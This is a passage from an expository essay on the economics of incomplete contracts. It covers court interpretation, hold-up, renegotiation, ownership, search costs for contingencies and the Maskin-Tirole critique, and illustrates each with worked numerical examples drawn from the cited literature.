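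Lawyers could follow the pattern from experience without knowing the theory. Negotiation is a more serious problem, because a vague term may lower the parties' combined costs but favour the one who can better afford a lawsuit. The other party then has a reason to insist on precision, even if it raises those costs.

### The case for literal reading

How much a short contract saves depends on who later interprets it. The legal scholar Richard Craswell observes in *The "Incomplete Contracts" Literature and Efficient Precautions* (2005) that a perfect court would be equivalent to a perfectly complete contract. If judges could always find the best act at no cost, the parties would not have to write it down.

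He then imagines a contract in which it would be best to excuse the seller if her costs rise by more than 127 percent. But some of her costs, such as profits she gave up elsewhere, are hard to prove, so the court may excuse her when it shouldn't, or force her to perform when doing so is wasteful.

Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott, who defend a more literal approach, doubt that courts are good at this work. Shavell cites them, and earlier work by Schwartz, for the view that courts often interpret contracts in ways the parties do not want. Bernstein's research on trade associations also supports this view.

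This is useful evidence because it concerns how merchants settle real disputes. But members of a trade association are in the same business and often deal in standard goods, so they can agree on precise terms fairly easily. We can infer less from their preferences about someone who renovates a kitchen once in twenty years.

Whether a judge should override a general term depends on how often the term is wrong and how often she would override it by mistake. Suppose the term is wrong for the parties in 3 percent of cases, and she recognizes every one of them. If she also overrides it wrongly in more than about 3 percent of the remaining cases, literal enforcement would be better, assuming that all mistakes are equally harmful. The same arithmetic applies to anyone deciding whether to depart from an instruction, including an AI agent.

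However, judges see only the cases that lead to disputes, and the parties are more likely to quarrel when a term fits badly. If the term is wrong in 40 percent of disputes, the same judge could wrongly override it in up to two-thirds of the others and still do as well as literal enforcement. Interpretation therefore looks much better, but it may also attract bad claims. A seller who merely regrets the price has little to gain from litigation if courts enforce the term as written, but he may try it if he thinks he can persuade a judge that his case is exceptional.

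The disagreement is therefore partly about facts that these models assume rather than measure, such as how often judges misread what parties want, how much those mistakes cost, and how many disputes a flexible approach encourages. Shavell reports one commentator's estimate that a quarter of contract cases concern interpretation, which shows that interpretation matters but not how often courts get it right.

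George Triantis notes in Marquette Lawyer (2015) that parties can choose for each provision of a contract whether a court should rely on the text or consider the context. They might want the delivery date read literally but let trade customs determine what counts as acceptable quality.

Katz describes several ways to get a more literal reading. A merger clause states that the document contains the whole agreement, which discourages a court from examining earlier negotiations. Another clause can require all later changes to be in writing. The parties can also choose arbitrators or the law of a place whose courts follow the text closely. None of these methods is certain to work. For example, a determined court can often find grounds to disregard a merger clause.

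Literal reading also makes wording matter more, so each side spends more on getting favourable words into the document and keeping the other side's out. It shifts power to lawyers from sales and purchasing staff, who may understand the deal better. A lender may also find it harder to learn the exact terms of a borrower's contracts than to observe how the borrower normally does business.

Katz expects these drawbacks to be worst for small, inexperienced traders, who struggle to check another company's standard form for bad terms. Large traders can control their documents more easily than they can supervise distant sales staff, so they have more reason to want a court to ignore what a salesperson said. They also make enough contracts that judges' random errors average out, though a consistent bias against them would not.

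## Leaving a matter to later bargaining or to one party's decision

Parties who leave a matter open and settle it themselves later pay to deal only with the events that happen. Suppose ten events could each disrupt a building project, each has a 5 percent chance of happening, and a contract term for each costs $500 to write. Covering all ten costs $5,000. If settling a problem after it arises takes $1,000 worth of everyone's time, and the parties can expect one problem in every two projects, waiting costs an average of $500 per project.

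Oliver Williamson compared planning for every event to deciding in advance how to cross every conceivable bridge. In a passage that Battigalli and Maggi quote, he described the alternative, in which "actual bridge-crossing choices are only addressed as events unfold".

Leaving a matter open also lets the parties decide it when they know more. Hart and Moore (1985), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, consider a buyer and a seller whose deal may depend on exchange rates, conditions in related markets, the chance of a strike in their industry or the threat of a war in the Middle East. The parties could describe some of these in advance but might not know how each would affect their costs and benefits until they had worked together for some time. Even a clear clause, such as one that halves deliveries if the exchange rate falls by a fifth, could therefore be a mistake.

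At the extreme, the parties could sign nothing. They would later trade if the item is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller, and bargain over the price. Hart and Moore accept that this leads to the right trades if bargaining works smoothly, but it may produce the wrong price. That matters if the parties dislike risk, or if the price they expect affects what they do beforehand.

### Hold-up

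Suppose a supplier can spend $60,000 on a mould for parts that only one customer uses. The parts are worth $100,000 to the customer and cost nothing to make once the mould exists, so the investment produces a joint gain of $40,000.

If the two sides wait until the mould is ready and then split the $100,000 equally, the supplier gets $50,000, which is $10,000 less than she spent. She foresees this, so she doesn't buy the mould, and both sides miss out on the gain.

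This is hold-up, and it can happen even when the customer is no greedier than most. By the time they bargain, the supplier has already spent the $60,000, and without an agreement her mould is useless. They are bargaining over the full $100,000, so an equal split may look fair. But if she expects an equal split, she will invest only when the investment produces at least twice what it costs.

An advance payment doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the customer gives the supplier $30,000 when they sign, she ends up with $30,000 if she doesn't buy the mould and $20,000 if she does. The customer could make the payment depend on her buying the mould, but many investments are harder to verify. A court can't easily tell, for example, how carefully a supplier has studied her customer's business.

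Hold-up also requires an investment that is worth much less outside the relationship. A supplier of ordinary screws can sell them to someone else if the customer demands a discount, so she risks little by leaving the price open.

### Agreeing on a price and leaving the rest open

If the supplier and customer set a price of $80,000 at the start, and it doesn't change, she will buy the mould and each side will gain $20,000. But later events may give one of them a reason to refuse to trade at that price. Hart and Moore work out how much the price then changes.

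In their model, a court can tell whether the parties traded and how much the buyer paid, but not which of them refused to trade. Either one can therefore walk away without a penalty. The parties can also agree at any time to replace the contract. If the contract price is $80,000, and the buyer pays nothing if there is no trade, the results in one version of the model are as follows:

| Worth to the buyer | Cost to the seller | Result |
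|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $50,000 | Trade at $80,000 |
| $100,000 | $90,000 | Trade at $90,000 |
| $70,000 | $50,000 | Trade at $70,000 |
| $70,000 | $90,000 | No trade |

The price changes only if one party would otherwise refuse a worthwhile trade, and then only enough to keep that party from refusing. The parties therefore make every worthwhile trade, and the seller can rely on her $80,000 in ordinary conditions.

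The seller is less well protected when costs are high. Suppose the item is worth $100,000 to the buyer and an investment would reduce her cost from $95,000 to $85,000. The buyer would have to raise the price to $95,000 without the investment but only to $85,000 with it, so he gets the whole saving. A fixed price therefore reduces hold-up but doesn't eliminate it. Economists disagree about whether the difficulty of describing events in advance has to cause such losses.

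Williamson recommended choosing an arrangement that makes it easy to adapt. If the goods are standard, the parties need little more than a market, because each can find someone else to trade with. If they have invested in each other, they may want a long contract with an arbitrator who knows the trade. If they also have to make frequent changes, it may be best for one firm to do both jobs, so that a manager can settle disagreements by giving an instruction. Combining the jobs in one firm has drawbacks, including bureaucracy and weaker incentives to save money, so Williamson did not recommend it for everything.

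### Letting one party give orders

Coase noticed that an employee agrees to follow directions within limits. In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, Simon (1951) modeled when this arrangement is better than a sales contract and how wide the limits should be.

For example, a museum hires an assistant for one day a week, either to catalogue objects or to guide visitors. Each week, one task is urgent and worth $300 to the museum, while the other is worth $100. Each task is equally likely to be the urgent one, and nobody knows at signing which it will be. The assistant would do a day of cataloguing for $80 and a day of guiding for $100.

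The joint gain averages $120 a week if the contract specifies cataloguing and $210 if the director can choose the task each week. Giving her the choice works well because the task matters a great deal to the museum and hardly at all to him. If the museum always needed cataloguing, a fixed task would do just as well.

The contract still needs to limit what the director can tell the assistant to do. Suppose she could also tell him to clear out the attic, which is worth $320 to the museum, but he would want $280 to do it. Because his wage is the same whatever he does, she would choose the attic every week, and the joint gain would fall to $40. If he expected this, he would also demand a much higher wage. Both are better off if the contract excludes this task, and she can still offer him extra money to do it if she needs it done.

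It therefore makes sense to let one party choose among tasks that the other finds about equally burdensome. A party who orders something costly should have to pay for it. Agreeing on a wage in advance also leaves less room for the grievances that can follow later bargaining. This is part of Hart and Moore's explanation for employment contracts in their work on how people perform when they feel shortchanged.

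### Deciding who controls what the contract leaves out

The right to give orders doesn't protect the assistant if he spends months learning a catalogue system that no other museum uses. When he asks for a raise, the museum can offer him little more than he could earn elsewhere. A contract can address this problem by giving the party who most needs protection the right to decide matters the contract doesn't mention.

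No contract can list every possible use of a factory, so someone must have the right to decide about the uses the contract leaves out. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart treat this right as the essence of ownership. Owning the factory lets a party do better if bargaining fails, so that party gets more when bargaining succeeds.

Suppose the supplier's $60,000 investment still creates $100,000 of value, but whoever owns the factory can now adapt the parts for other buyers. If the supplier owns it, she could earn $40,000 from her investment without the customer. They split the remaining $60,000 evenly, so she gets $70,000 and is willing to invest. If the customer owns the factory, the supplier could earn nothing on her own, so she gets only $50,000, which is less than she invested.

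The customer can also make an investment that costs $20,000 and adds $30,000 of value. If he owns the factory, he could get $20,000 of that value without the supplier, so his return after bargaining is $25,000. If he doesn't own it, his return is $15,000.

| | Supplier owns the factory | Customer owns the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's return on $60,000 | $70,000 | $50,000 |
| Customer's return on $20,000 | $15,000 | $25,000 |
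| Who invests | Supplier | Customer |
| Joint gain | $40,000 | $10,000 |

The supplier should own the factory because her investment matters more. The parties still miss the $10,000 gain from the customer's investment, because protecting the supplier leaves the customer exposed. But a single sentence about ownership covers any number of events that nobody had to foresee.

If one company buys the other, people inside the merged firm still want different things. Baldenius points out in *Ownership, incentives, and the hold-up problem* that division managers tend to maximize their own division's profit, a tendency that proposals for mergers often ignore. In his model, the owners of a merged firm respond by tying the managers' pay less closely to profit, so that the managers bargain more cooperatively. The merged firm then invests more and earns more than the two separate companies would. A merger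 helps in this model partly because the owners can change how the managers are paid.

### Writing one contract or amending it each month

Even without hold-up, the parties have to compare the cost of one long contract with that of many short ones. Battigalli and Maggi study a relationship in which the parties can write or amend a contract in each period, after they see what has happened. A short contract then doesn't need to describe events, but the parties may have to describe the required behaviour repeatedly.

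The greenhouse owner pays $20 to describe the heating and $30 to define cold weather. Suppose each month is either cold or warm, and she and the caretaker know which when it begins. She can pay $50 once for a contract that covers both kinds of month, or she can pay $20 to write "heat the greenhouse" and another $20 to amend it each time the weather changes.

If the job has a 90 percent chance of continuing from each month to the next, she can expect it to last nine more months. With a 10 percent chance that the weather changes each month, she will make 0.9 amendments on average, costing $18. Defining cold weather would cost $30, so short contracts are cheaper.

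If the chance of a change is 30 percent, the amendments cost $54, so the longer contract is cheaper. It is also cheaper if the chance of a change stays at 10 percent but the job has a 95 percent chance of continuing each month. She can then expect the job to last 19 more months, and the amendments cost $38.

Uncertainty is therefore a reason to write more in this model, because the parties would otherwise have to return to the same matter repeatedly. People often give uncertainty as a reason to wait, and that can also be right when an event may happen only once and can be left to later bargaining.

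The owner can also wait for the first change before writing the longer clause, which Battigalli and Maggi call enrichment. This can cost less than writing the full contract at the start or amending it repeatedly. Suppose the job has a 95 percent chance of continuing each month, a cold month has a 5 percent chance of being followed by a warm one, and a warm month has an even chance of being followed by a cold one. Starting in a cold month, the full contract costs $50, repeated amendments cost about $53 on average, and enrichment costs about $44. With enrichment, the owner defines cold weather only once she has reason to expect frequent changes, which may never happen. Battigalli and Maggi cite a study of American natural gas contracts, many of which gained contingent clauses over time.

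These results depend on how the parties can word a contract. If ten tasks each depend on a different yes-or-no event, ten clauses cover every combination. A contract that had to list each combination separately, as in Dye's approach, would need 1,024 entries, and short contracts would usually be cheaper.

The model also assumes that neither side invests before the bargaining. If the caretaker had moved across the country for the job, monthly negotiations could leave him in the same position as the supplier with the mould.

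### Fixed prices and reimbursed costs

In construction, the choice of how much to design in advance is tied to how the buyer pays the builder. Under a fixed-price contract, the builder receives an agreed sum and keeps any savings. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer reimburses the builder's costs and pays a fee on top.

A fixed price gives the builder a good reason to cut costs. But if the plans turn out to be wrong, the buyer has to negotiate a price for each change with a builder who is already on site. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer pays for the extra work, so they have less to argue about, but the builder has little reason to save the buyer money.

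Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, model a buyer who also has to pay for the design, and find that cost-plus contracts are better for more complex projects. As an invented example, suppose a fixed price leads the builder to save $100,000, but each later change costs $20,000 in delay and negotiation that cost-plus would avoid. If the project is complex enough to need more than five changes, cost-plus is cheaper overall.

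For a warehouse, a detailed design costs $30,000 and leaves one change to negotiate, which costs another $20,000, for a total of $50,000. A rough design costs $10,000, but using it with a cost-plus contract gives up the $100,000 saving, for a total of $110,000. The buyer should therefore pay for the detailed design and agree on a fixed price.

For a hospital, a detailed design costs $150,000 and still leaves eight changes, for a total of $310,000. A rough design costs $50,000, and the total under a cost-plus contract is $150,000. The buyer should therefore start with the rough design and reimburse the builder's costs.

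If it cost nothing to negotiate changes, a fixed price would be better for both buildings. The argument therefore depends on how much these negotiations cost. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014) finds that the costs are significant in highway paving.

### When cheap renegotiation does harm

Parties should not always make renegotiation as easy as possible. Schwartz and Watson (2001), in *The Law and Economics of Costly Contracting*, give an example in which the parties would rather lose part of the gain from renegotiation.

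A seller can make an investment that nobody else can observe, at a cost of $20,000 if we read the original figures as thousands of dollars. If she invests, the good has a 50 percent chance of being worth $80,000 to the buyer, a 25 percent chance of being worth $20,000, and a 25 percent chance of being a nuisance that would cost him $20,000 to accept. If she doesn't invest, it has a 75 percent chance of being worth $20,000 and is otherwise a nuisance. If they trade except when the good is a nuisance, their joint gain after the cost of any investment averages $25,000 if she invests and $15,000 if she doesn't.

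If the parties have only a simple contract and split the gain from renegotiation equally, investing raises the seller's average share by $15,000. This is less than the $20,000 she would spend, so she doesn't invest.

They could instead write an option contract, which lets the buyer take the good at one price or decline it and pay a lower fee. A bigger difference between the price and the fee gives the seller more reason to invest, because she gains more when the buyer takes the good. But the buyer can also decline a good worth $80,000 and then renegotiate. If renegotiation is free, he can get $40,000 that way, so he will take the good only if the difference is $40,000 or less. With that limit, the seller still gains only $15,000 from investing.

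Suppose now that delay and legal fees use up a fifth of the gain from any renegotiation. Declining the good becomes less attractive to the buyer, so the difference can rise to $48,000. This is just enough to make the seller invest. The table shows the average joint gain from the option contract before the cost of writing it:

| Share of the renegotiation gain that the parties keep | Does the seller invest? | Joint gain |
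|---|---|---|
| All of it | No | $15,000 |
| Four-fifths | Yes | $24,000 |
| None | Yes | $20,000 |

The parties don't want to make renegotiation impossible either, because they would then miss the trade when the good is worth only $20,000.

A more complicated contract could get the full $25,000. It would have both parties report what the good is worth and penalize them if their reports differ. The parties would want to rule out renegotiation, which would only interfere with this contract. Schwartz and Watson assume that the complicated contract costs twice as much to write as the option contract. In that case, the complicated contract is best if the option contract costs less than $1,000, the option contract is best if it costs between $1,000 and $9,000, and the simple contract is best if the option contract costs more than $9,000.

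This result depends heavily on the exact numbers. If the investment cost $15,000 instead of $20,000, the option contract would work even with free renegotiation. Real parties also can't arrange to waste exactly a fifth of a gain. But the reasoning applies more widely, because a party who can easily reopen a deal has less reason to honour its terms.

Schwartz and Watson argue that courts should therefore let parties decide how difficult renegotiation will be, and should enforce a ban if the parties agree to one. Two firms can't easily get around the present law by promising to pay a third firm if they renegotiate. The third firm gets nothing if they keep to the original contract, so it would accept a small sum to waive the penalty. The penalty would deter them only if a court let the third firm collect it in full even after promising to waive it, and Schwartz and Watson doubt that courts would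 allow this.

Commodity traders often use simple contracts with a fixed price even though market prices move a lot, so they expect to ask each other for adjustments. A trader may hesitate to make a concession if an arbitrator could later treat it as a promise to make the same concession again. Many trade associations therefore exclude evidence of past concessions from disputes, which makes concessions less risky.

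## Deciding how long to spend looking for contingencies

An owner who knows about oak shortages but leaves them out of her contract has decided that a clause is not worth the trouble. She can't make that decision about an insect pest that attacks oak if she has never heard of it. To find such events before signing, the parties have to think, read old contracts or pay advisers. The cost of doing this is the search cost, which is separate from the cost of writing a term for an event they have already thought of.

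Tirole (2008), in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, gives the example of a rise in the price of oil, which anyone could foresee. A contract can easily link its price to the price of oil, but the parties may still sign a fixed-price contract because nobody thought about oil. They know that they have probably missed something, and Tirole describes them as unaware but aware that they are unaware.

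Some events are impossible to describe beforehand, however long the parties think. A firm that hires a laboratory to invent a new glue can't describe the glue in the contract, because the laboratory hasn't invented it yet. But Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, argues that the parties to such a contract still know that the work may succeed, and may have a good idea of what success would be worth.

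Looking for contingencies can be expensive. Tirole cites British deals in which private firms build and run public facilities. Negotiating the London Underground deal cost £180 million, excluding the bidders' spending. In similar deals for the National Health Service, outside advisers alone cost about 3.7 percent of the project's value on average. These figures also include bargaining and drafting, so they don't show the cost of search alone.

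### When more thinking stops paying

In Tirole's model, a buyer and a seller start with a standard design that may turn out to be wrong. The design can be a physical product or the contract itself. Before signing, the buyer can put effort into looking for a better one.

Suppose a clinic orders a booking system from a software company. The standard system costs the company $30,000 to make and is worth $60,000 to the clinic if it suits how the clinic works. There is a 40 percent chance that it doesn't, in which case it is worth only $40,000. The company can fix it later by rewriting some of the code, which costs $3,000. If the clinic asks for the right system at the start, it costs no more to make than the standard one.

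Tirole writes *ρ* (rho) for the probability that the standard design is wrong and *a* for the cost of fixing it later. If the design is wrong, a review before signing has a probability *b* of revealing the better one. If the review reveals nothing, the clinic can't tell whether the design is right or the review missed the problem.

The parties' combined cost is the cost of the review, *T*(*b*), plus the average cost of later fixes, *ρ*(1 − *b*)*a*. Raising *b* slightly increases the first and reduces the second. The total is lowest when the two changes cancel out:

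*T*′(*b*) = *ρa*

Here *T*′(*b*) is the marginal cost of thinking, which rises as the clinic looks for less and less obvious problems. In the example, *ρa* is $1,200, so the clinic should keep searching until another percentage point of *b* costs $12. The table uses invented review costs, rounded to the nearest $10:

| Chance of finding the problem | Cost of the review | Average cost of later fixes | Total |
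|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| 25% | $140 | $900 | $1,040 |
| 50% | $700 | $600 | $1,300 |
| 75% | $2,290 | $300 | $2,590 |

With these costs, the best review has a 25 percent chance of finding the problem. The $20,000 loss from using the wrong system doesn't affect this figure, because the parties will fix the system anyway. Thinking ahead can save them only the $3,000 cost of the fix.

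To use this rule, the parties need an estimate of *ρ*. A company that has sold the standard system to 200 clinics can estimate it from how many of them later asked for changes, even if it doesn't know what it has missed this time. Parties to a new kind of deal have much less to go on.

### Why a buyer may search too much

The clinic pays for its own review and cares about its own savings. If the system turns out to be wrong, the clinic also faces hold-up by the company that made it, and this risk affects how much the clinic thinks before signing.

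Suppose both sides expect the clinic to carry out the 50 percent review. Out of 100 such clinics, 40 need a different system and 20 of them find this out in time. The other 80 order the standard system, which is wrong for 20 of them, or 25 percent. Before any fix, the standard system is worth an average of $55,000 to a clinic that orders it. If the two sides split the gain equally, the price is $42,500. A clinic that asks for the right system pays $45,000, so the price of the standard system includes a $2,500 discount for the risk of hold-up.

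If the standard system proves wrong, fixing it adds $20,000 of value and costs the company $3,000. The two sides split the $17,000 gain equally, so the clinic pays $11,500 for the fix and $54,000 in total. Finding the problem before signing would have saved the clinic $9,000. Only $3,000 of this is a saving for the two sides together. The other $6,000 is money the clinic would have kept instead of paying to the company.

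The standard system has a 40 percent chance of being wrong, so another percentage point of *b* is worth $36 to the clinic but only $12 to the two sides together. In the table, another point of *b* costs $36 in review once *b* reaches 50 percent, so the clinic stops there, as the company expected. The review and later fixes then cost $1,300 in total, more than if the clinic had done no review.

In general, the buyer searches until

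*T*′(*b*) = *ρ*(*a* + *h* − *d*)

where *h* is the extra amount the seller would gain from a hold-up and *d* is the discount on the standard design. The fear of hold-up makes the buyer search more. The discount makes the buyer search less, because a buyer who asks for a different design has to give it up. If *h* is larger than *d*, the buyer searches too much.

Tirole calls a contract more complete if the parties have done more to find the right design, even if the text isn't any longer. In this sense, a contract can be too complete. This is clearest when fixing the contract later costs nothing. Any search then leaves the two sides worse off in total, but the clinic in the example would still spend about $530 on searching to protect itself.

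An expensive fix can have the opposite effect. If rewriting the code cost $18,000, the company would gain only $1,000 from a hold-up, but the discount would be nearly $1,900. The clinic would then search slightly too little, because the company would bear part of the cost of a missed problem.

### What each side looks for

The software company may spot the problem first, but it has little reason to mention it. In the original example, it would lose $2,500 through the discount and gain $8,500 from the later fix, so keeping quiet is worth $6,000. It also can't sell the information, because describing the better system tells the clinic all it needs to know. Tirole concludes that each side tends to look for bad news for itself. The buyer looks for ways the product may not suit him, and the seller looks for obligations that may cost more than she expects.

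The clinic also has much less reason to search after it signs. If it finds the problem in time to avoid the cost of a fix, it has to share the $3,000 saving with the company, so it gains $1,500 instead of $9,000. A buyer who plans to sign now and read the details later therefore gives up most of the benefit of reading them.

Competition between software companies generally doesn't solve this problem, because the clinic will still depend on whichever company it chooses. Tirole finds that competition generally leaves the buyer's search unchanged. Companies bid less for the standard system because they expect to make money on later changes. Competition can even increase total search, because a company that bids low loses money if the clinic never needs a change, so it has a reason to investigate too.

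A buyer who is good at spotting problems avoids paying for some later fixes, but sellers who know he has this skill offer him a smaller discount. Tirole notes that a buyer would ideally have the skill without appearing to.

### When the parties expect to deal again

A company that wants the clinic's future business may fix the system and charge only what the work costs. If the clinic could rely on this, it would expect to save only $3,000 by finding the problem early, and it would lose a smaller discount. It would then choose a review that costs about $100 instead of $700 and has about a 22 percent chance of finding the problem. Tirole therefore predicts that contracts will be less complete when the parties trust each other to keep to the spirit of an agreement.

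Economists had usually assumed that firms form lasting relationships because their contracts are incomplete. Tirole thinks that firms also leave contracts incomplete because they have lasting relationships. A researcher who finds short contracts between long-standing partners therefore can't tell from this alone whether the partners wrote less because they trusted each other, or had to rely on trust because writing more was difficult.

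The same problem arises with ownership. If the clinic owned the software company's code and could change it itself, it would not need to fear a hold-up, so it would search less before signing. Its contract would then be incomplete because of the ownership arrangement, whereas in the models of ownership described earlier, the parties choose an owner because their contract is incomplete.

The parties could also wait to sign until the clinic knows what it needs. Suppose a later fix would be free and the delay would cost the two sides $800, split equally. The clinic would rather lose $400 from waiting than spend $530 on a review. But the two sides together would lose less if the clinic did the review, and less still if it signed without one and accepted the risk.

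Tirole assumes that the parties know how likely the standard design is to be wrong and how much they would lose if it were, and that they respond to these figures consistently. Real buyers may be overconfident about a familiar form, or worry too much after a recent bad experience. His argument is therefore more useful for comparing situations than for predicting how many hours a given buyer will spend. It implies that a buyer should search harder when a later fix would be expensive or the seller would have a strong bargaining position, and that some of this effort benefits the buyer only at the seller's expense.

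### Postponing the thinking

The parties may have a list of events and still not know what they would want done in each. Working this out delays the project. In *Satisficing contracts*, Bolton and Faure-Grimaud (2010) study two parties who have to decide how much of this thinking to do before they start. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for settling on something good enough instead of looking for the best.

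Suppose two partners want to open a restaurant. It would take them a month to work out what to do if the landlord sells the building, and opening a month late would cost them $6,000 in profit. There is a 5 percent chance that the landlord will sell. If they open without a plan and he does sell, they will lose $20,000 while they decide what to do. Postponing the decision therefore costs an average of $1,000, so they should open the restaurant now. They should settle the matter first only if the chance of a sale is greater than 30 percent.

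However, one partner may be more cautious than the other. She worries that if the landlord sells, her partner will want to borrow heavily to buy the building, so she may refuse to sign until they have discussed every possibility. If the contract gives her the right to decide how they respond to a sale, she can sign at once and think it through later. Her partner may agree to this because he is in a hurry to open.

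Bolton and Faure-Grimaud show that such contracts can arise even when the parties could have specified the later decision and a court would have enforced it. Control is useful here because the person who has it can put off thinking about the decision, whereas in the earlier ownership example it protected a supplier who had invested in a relationship.

Leaving details until later works less well when the parties want very different things. In *Satisficing Contracts*, a short summary of the work, Bolton (2009) explains that each side may then fear what the other would do with control. If the cautious partner might close the restaurant and take a job elsewhere, the other will want the contract to limit her choices. People with conflicting aims are also less willing to say what they honestly think, so they gain less from waiting to settle the details. For both reasons, they write more complete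 contracts.

The parties can sign a binding outline of the deal before they have thought everything through, and continue to negotiate the details. This is common in business but absent from most economic models. Bolton also points out that better courts may not lead to more detailed contracts. If two partners left an event out because thinking about it would take a month, it would still take a month with a more reliable judge.

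### Events that nobody can describe in advance

A contract is a finite text, but events can differ in endless ways. In 1994 the economists Luca Anderlini and Leonardo Felli treated a contract as instructions that a computer could follow to find the required act, in a finite number of steps, from a description of what happened. There are more ways of matching acts to events than there are finite texts, so the parties may want an arrangement that no contract can express exactly.

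A contract can work well without describing circumstances exactly. Suppose the ideal insurance payment to a farmer depends on the exact rainfall, to any number of decimal places. A contract that rounds the rainfall to the nearest millimetre will work almost as well, provided that slightly more rain calls for only a slightly different payment. Anderlini and Felli found that under conditions like these, a finite contract can come as close to the ideal as the parties want. The limits of language are a more serious problem when a tiny difference in circumstances calls for a completely different act.

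Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, objected more generally to the idea that contracts omit terms because nobody can describe the relevant events in advance. Economic models of these contracts usually assume that people can work out their average gain from each contract and investment. Anyone who can do this must know what payoffs are possible and how likely each one is. Maskin and Tirole argued that such people can write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

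Suppose, for example, that a successful glue would be worth $1 million to the firm. Under the glue contract, the laboratory describes a glue when the research is over, and the firm either accepts it and pays $700,000 or rejects it and pays nothing. The firm gains $300,000 by accepting a glue that works, and it rejects one that doesn't. The laboratory therefore has as much reason to work hard as if the contract had described the glue exactly.

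In this example, the parties know what a successful glue is worth. Maskin and Tirole also show what they can do when the values depend on later events and a court can't observe them. After those events, one party states which acts are possible and what each would be worth to both sides. The contract contains a formula for choosing an act based on these values. The other party can then challenge the statement.

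For example, suppose the first party claims that an act is worth $50,000 to her, and the second thinks it is worth more to her. He can challenge her by offering a choice between the act and $51,000 without it. She will take the money if she told the truth, so choosing the act shows that she understated its value. She pays a large penalty if the challenge succeeds, and both parties pay one if it fails. If both understand this, she tells the truth and he doesn't challenge her.

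The parties don't even have to list the acts and their values if one proposes an act and the other accepts it. The full procedure begins only if the other party refuses, and he must pay a small fee for refusing.

### What the objection depends on

Maskin and Tirole argue that economists who assume people are this capable can't explain their simple contracts by the difficulty of describing events, unless they give a further argument. They don't claim that describing events is easy in practice, or that people actually write contracts like this.

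The result holds only if both parties know the values once the event has happened and a court can check whether a proposed act is possible. The things nobody could describe must also matter only through their effect on the remaining payoffs.

Maskin and Tirole give an example in which this last condition fails. A worker makes a widget that may be of high or low quality. Hard work makes high quality more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The widget is also blue if he worked hard and red if he didn't, though nobody cares about its colour. If the parties could foresee this, the contract would pay him for a blue widget whatever its quality, so he wouldn't lose pay through bad luck. If they can't foresee it, no later procedure based on what the widget is worth to them can reveal its colour. His pay then has to depend on quality, and he bears a risk that a contract that specified colour would have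 removed.

In many ordinary jobs, employers want to use such evidence of effort. But Maskin and Tirole found that almost none of the incomplete-contract models they knew of relied on cases like this, so their objection applied to nearly all of them.

### Renegotiation and complexity

A more familiar weakness of the glue contract is that the firm can reject a glue that works, pay nothing, and then offer to buy it in a new deal. If the firm and the laboratory split the $1 million equally, the firm pays $500,000 instead of $700,000. A laboratory that expects this won't begin the research if it would cost $600,000.

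Tirole shows in his survey that a cleverer contract doesn't solve this problem. The firm can always act as if the research had failed, and a court can't tell the difference if the contract doesn't describe the glue. The firm can therefore keep at least half the value of the invention, and if the laboratory needs more than half, a contract doesn't help. If the parties could describe the glue in advance, a court could order the firm to pay the agreed price.

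In this case, one side's effort produces something valuable to the other. Ilya Segal (1999) and Hart and Moore, in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), instead studied investments that mainly benefit the party who makes them, such as one that reduces a seller's own costs. A contract usually protects these investments better, because the seller keeps the savings if the price is fixed. The three economists answer the objection by arguing that this protection can disappear when there are very many things the parties might trade and they can't rule out renegotiation.

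A rough example shows why the number of possibilities matters. The supplier with the $60,000 mould received $80,000 under a fixed price and $50,000 if she had to bargain afterwards. Suppose the customer will need one of several equally likely designs, and the contract can name only one. If it names the wrong one, the two sides drop the contract and bargain. With two possible designs, the supplier can expect $65,000 on average, which covers the cost of the mould, so she invests. With ten, the average falls to $53,000 and she doesn't invest.

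The parties could try to do better by agreeing on a procedure for choosing the design later. Segal, and Hart and Moore, show that even the best procedure may achieve very little when there are enough possible designs. Some designs are cheap and nearly worthless, while others are needlessly expensive, so each side can use the procedure to press for an outcome that suits it and then renegotiate from there. In the extreme case, the parties do no better than they would without a contract. Hart and Moore had already found in their earlier paper that the freedom to replace a contract severely limits what a built-in revision scheme can do.

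Maskin and Tirole argue that if renegotiation harms fully rational parties, they should be able to find some way to prevent it. They also prove that, in the kind of model economists normally use, parties who are even slightly averse to risk are no worse off for being unable to describe events, whether or not they can renegotiate.

The two sides have therefore proved different things under different assumptions. The assumption that parties can't rule out renegotiation seems more realistic, because courts generally don't enforce a promise never to modify a contract. The procedure with challenges also depends on large penalties, which a court may refuse to enforce, and on each party trusting the other to reason through every step correctly. But these problems come from courts and human reasoning, so they don't show that the difficulty of describing events is enough by itself to make contracts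 incomplete.

Economists kept using the theory despite the dispute, and Hart later shared a Nobel Prize for this work. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) dates the work to the summer of 1983. The original models of ownership did not explain why contracts were incomplete, which critics such as Maskin and Tirole considered a major weakness (Klein, 2013, *Hart on Incomplete Contracts*). Hart has since proposed a different explanation, based on how the terms of a contract affect what each side feels entitled to.

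## What a proposed clause reveals about the party who proposes it

Economists had an earlier explanation for why contracts omit clauses that are easy to write. A party who asks for protection against an event suggests that the event is likely, and the other party may charge more or refuse to deal. Rasmusen gives the example of a professional athlete who asks his employer for extra health insurance. The employer may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that he isn't feeling well, and offer him a lower salary. If a manufacturer asks a supplier to guarantee a minimum quantity each month, the supplier may guess that the manufacturer has nowhere else to buy and raise the price.

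Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart add the example of a buyer who proposes a low penalty for backing out, which suggests that he expects to back out. If an employer proposes that wages fall when an index of industry costs rises, a worker may think the employer already expects the index to rise.

In each case, one side knows, or seems to know, something the other doesn't. Even someone with nothing to hide, such as a healthy athlete who wants better insurance, may not propose a clause for fear of giving a bad impression.

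### How private information adds to the cost of a clause

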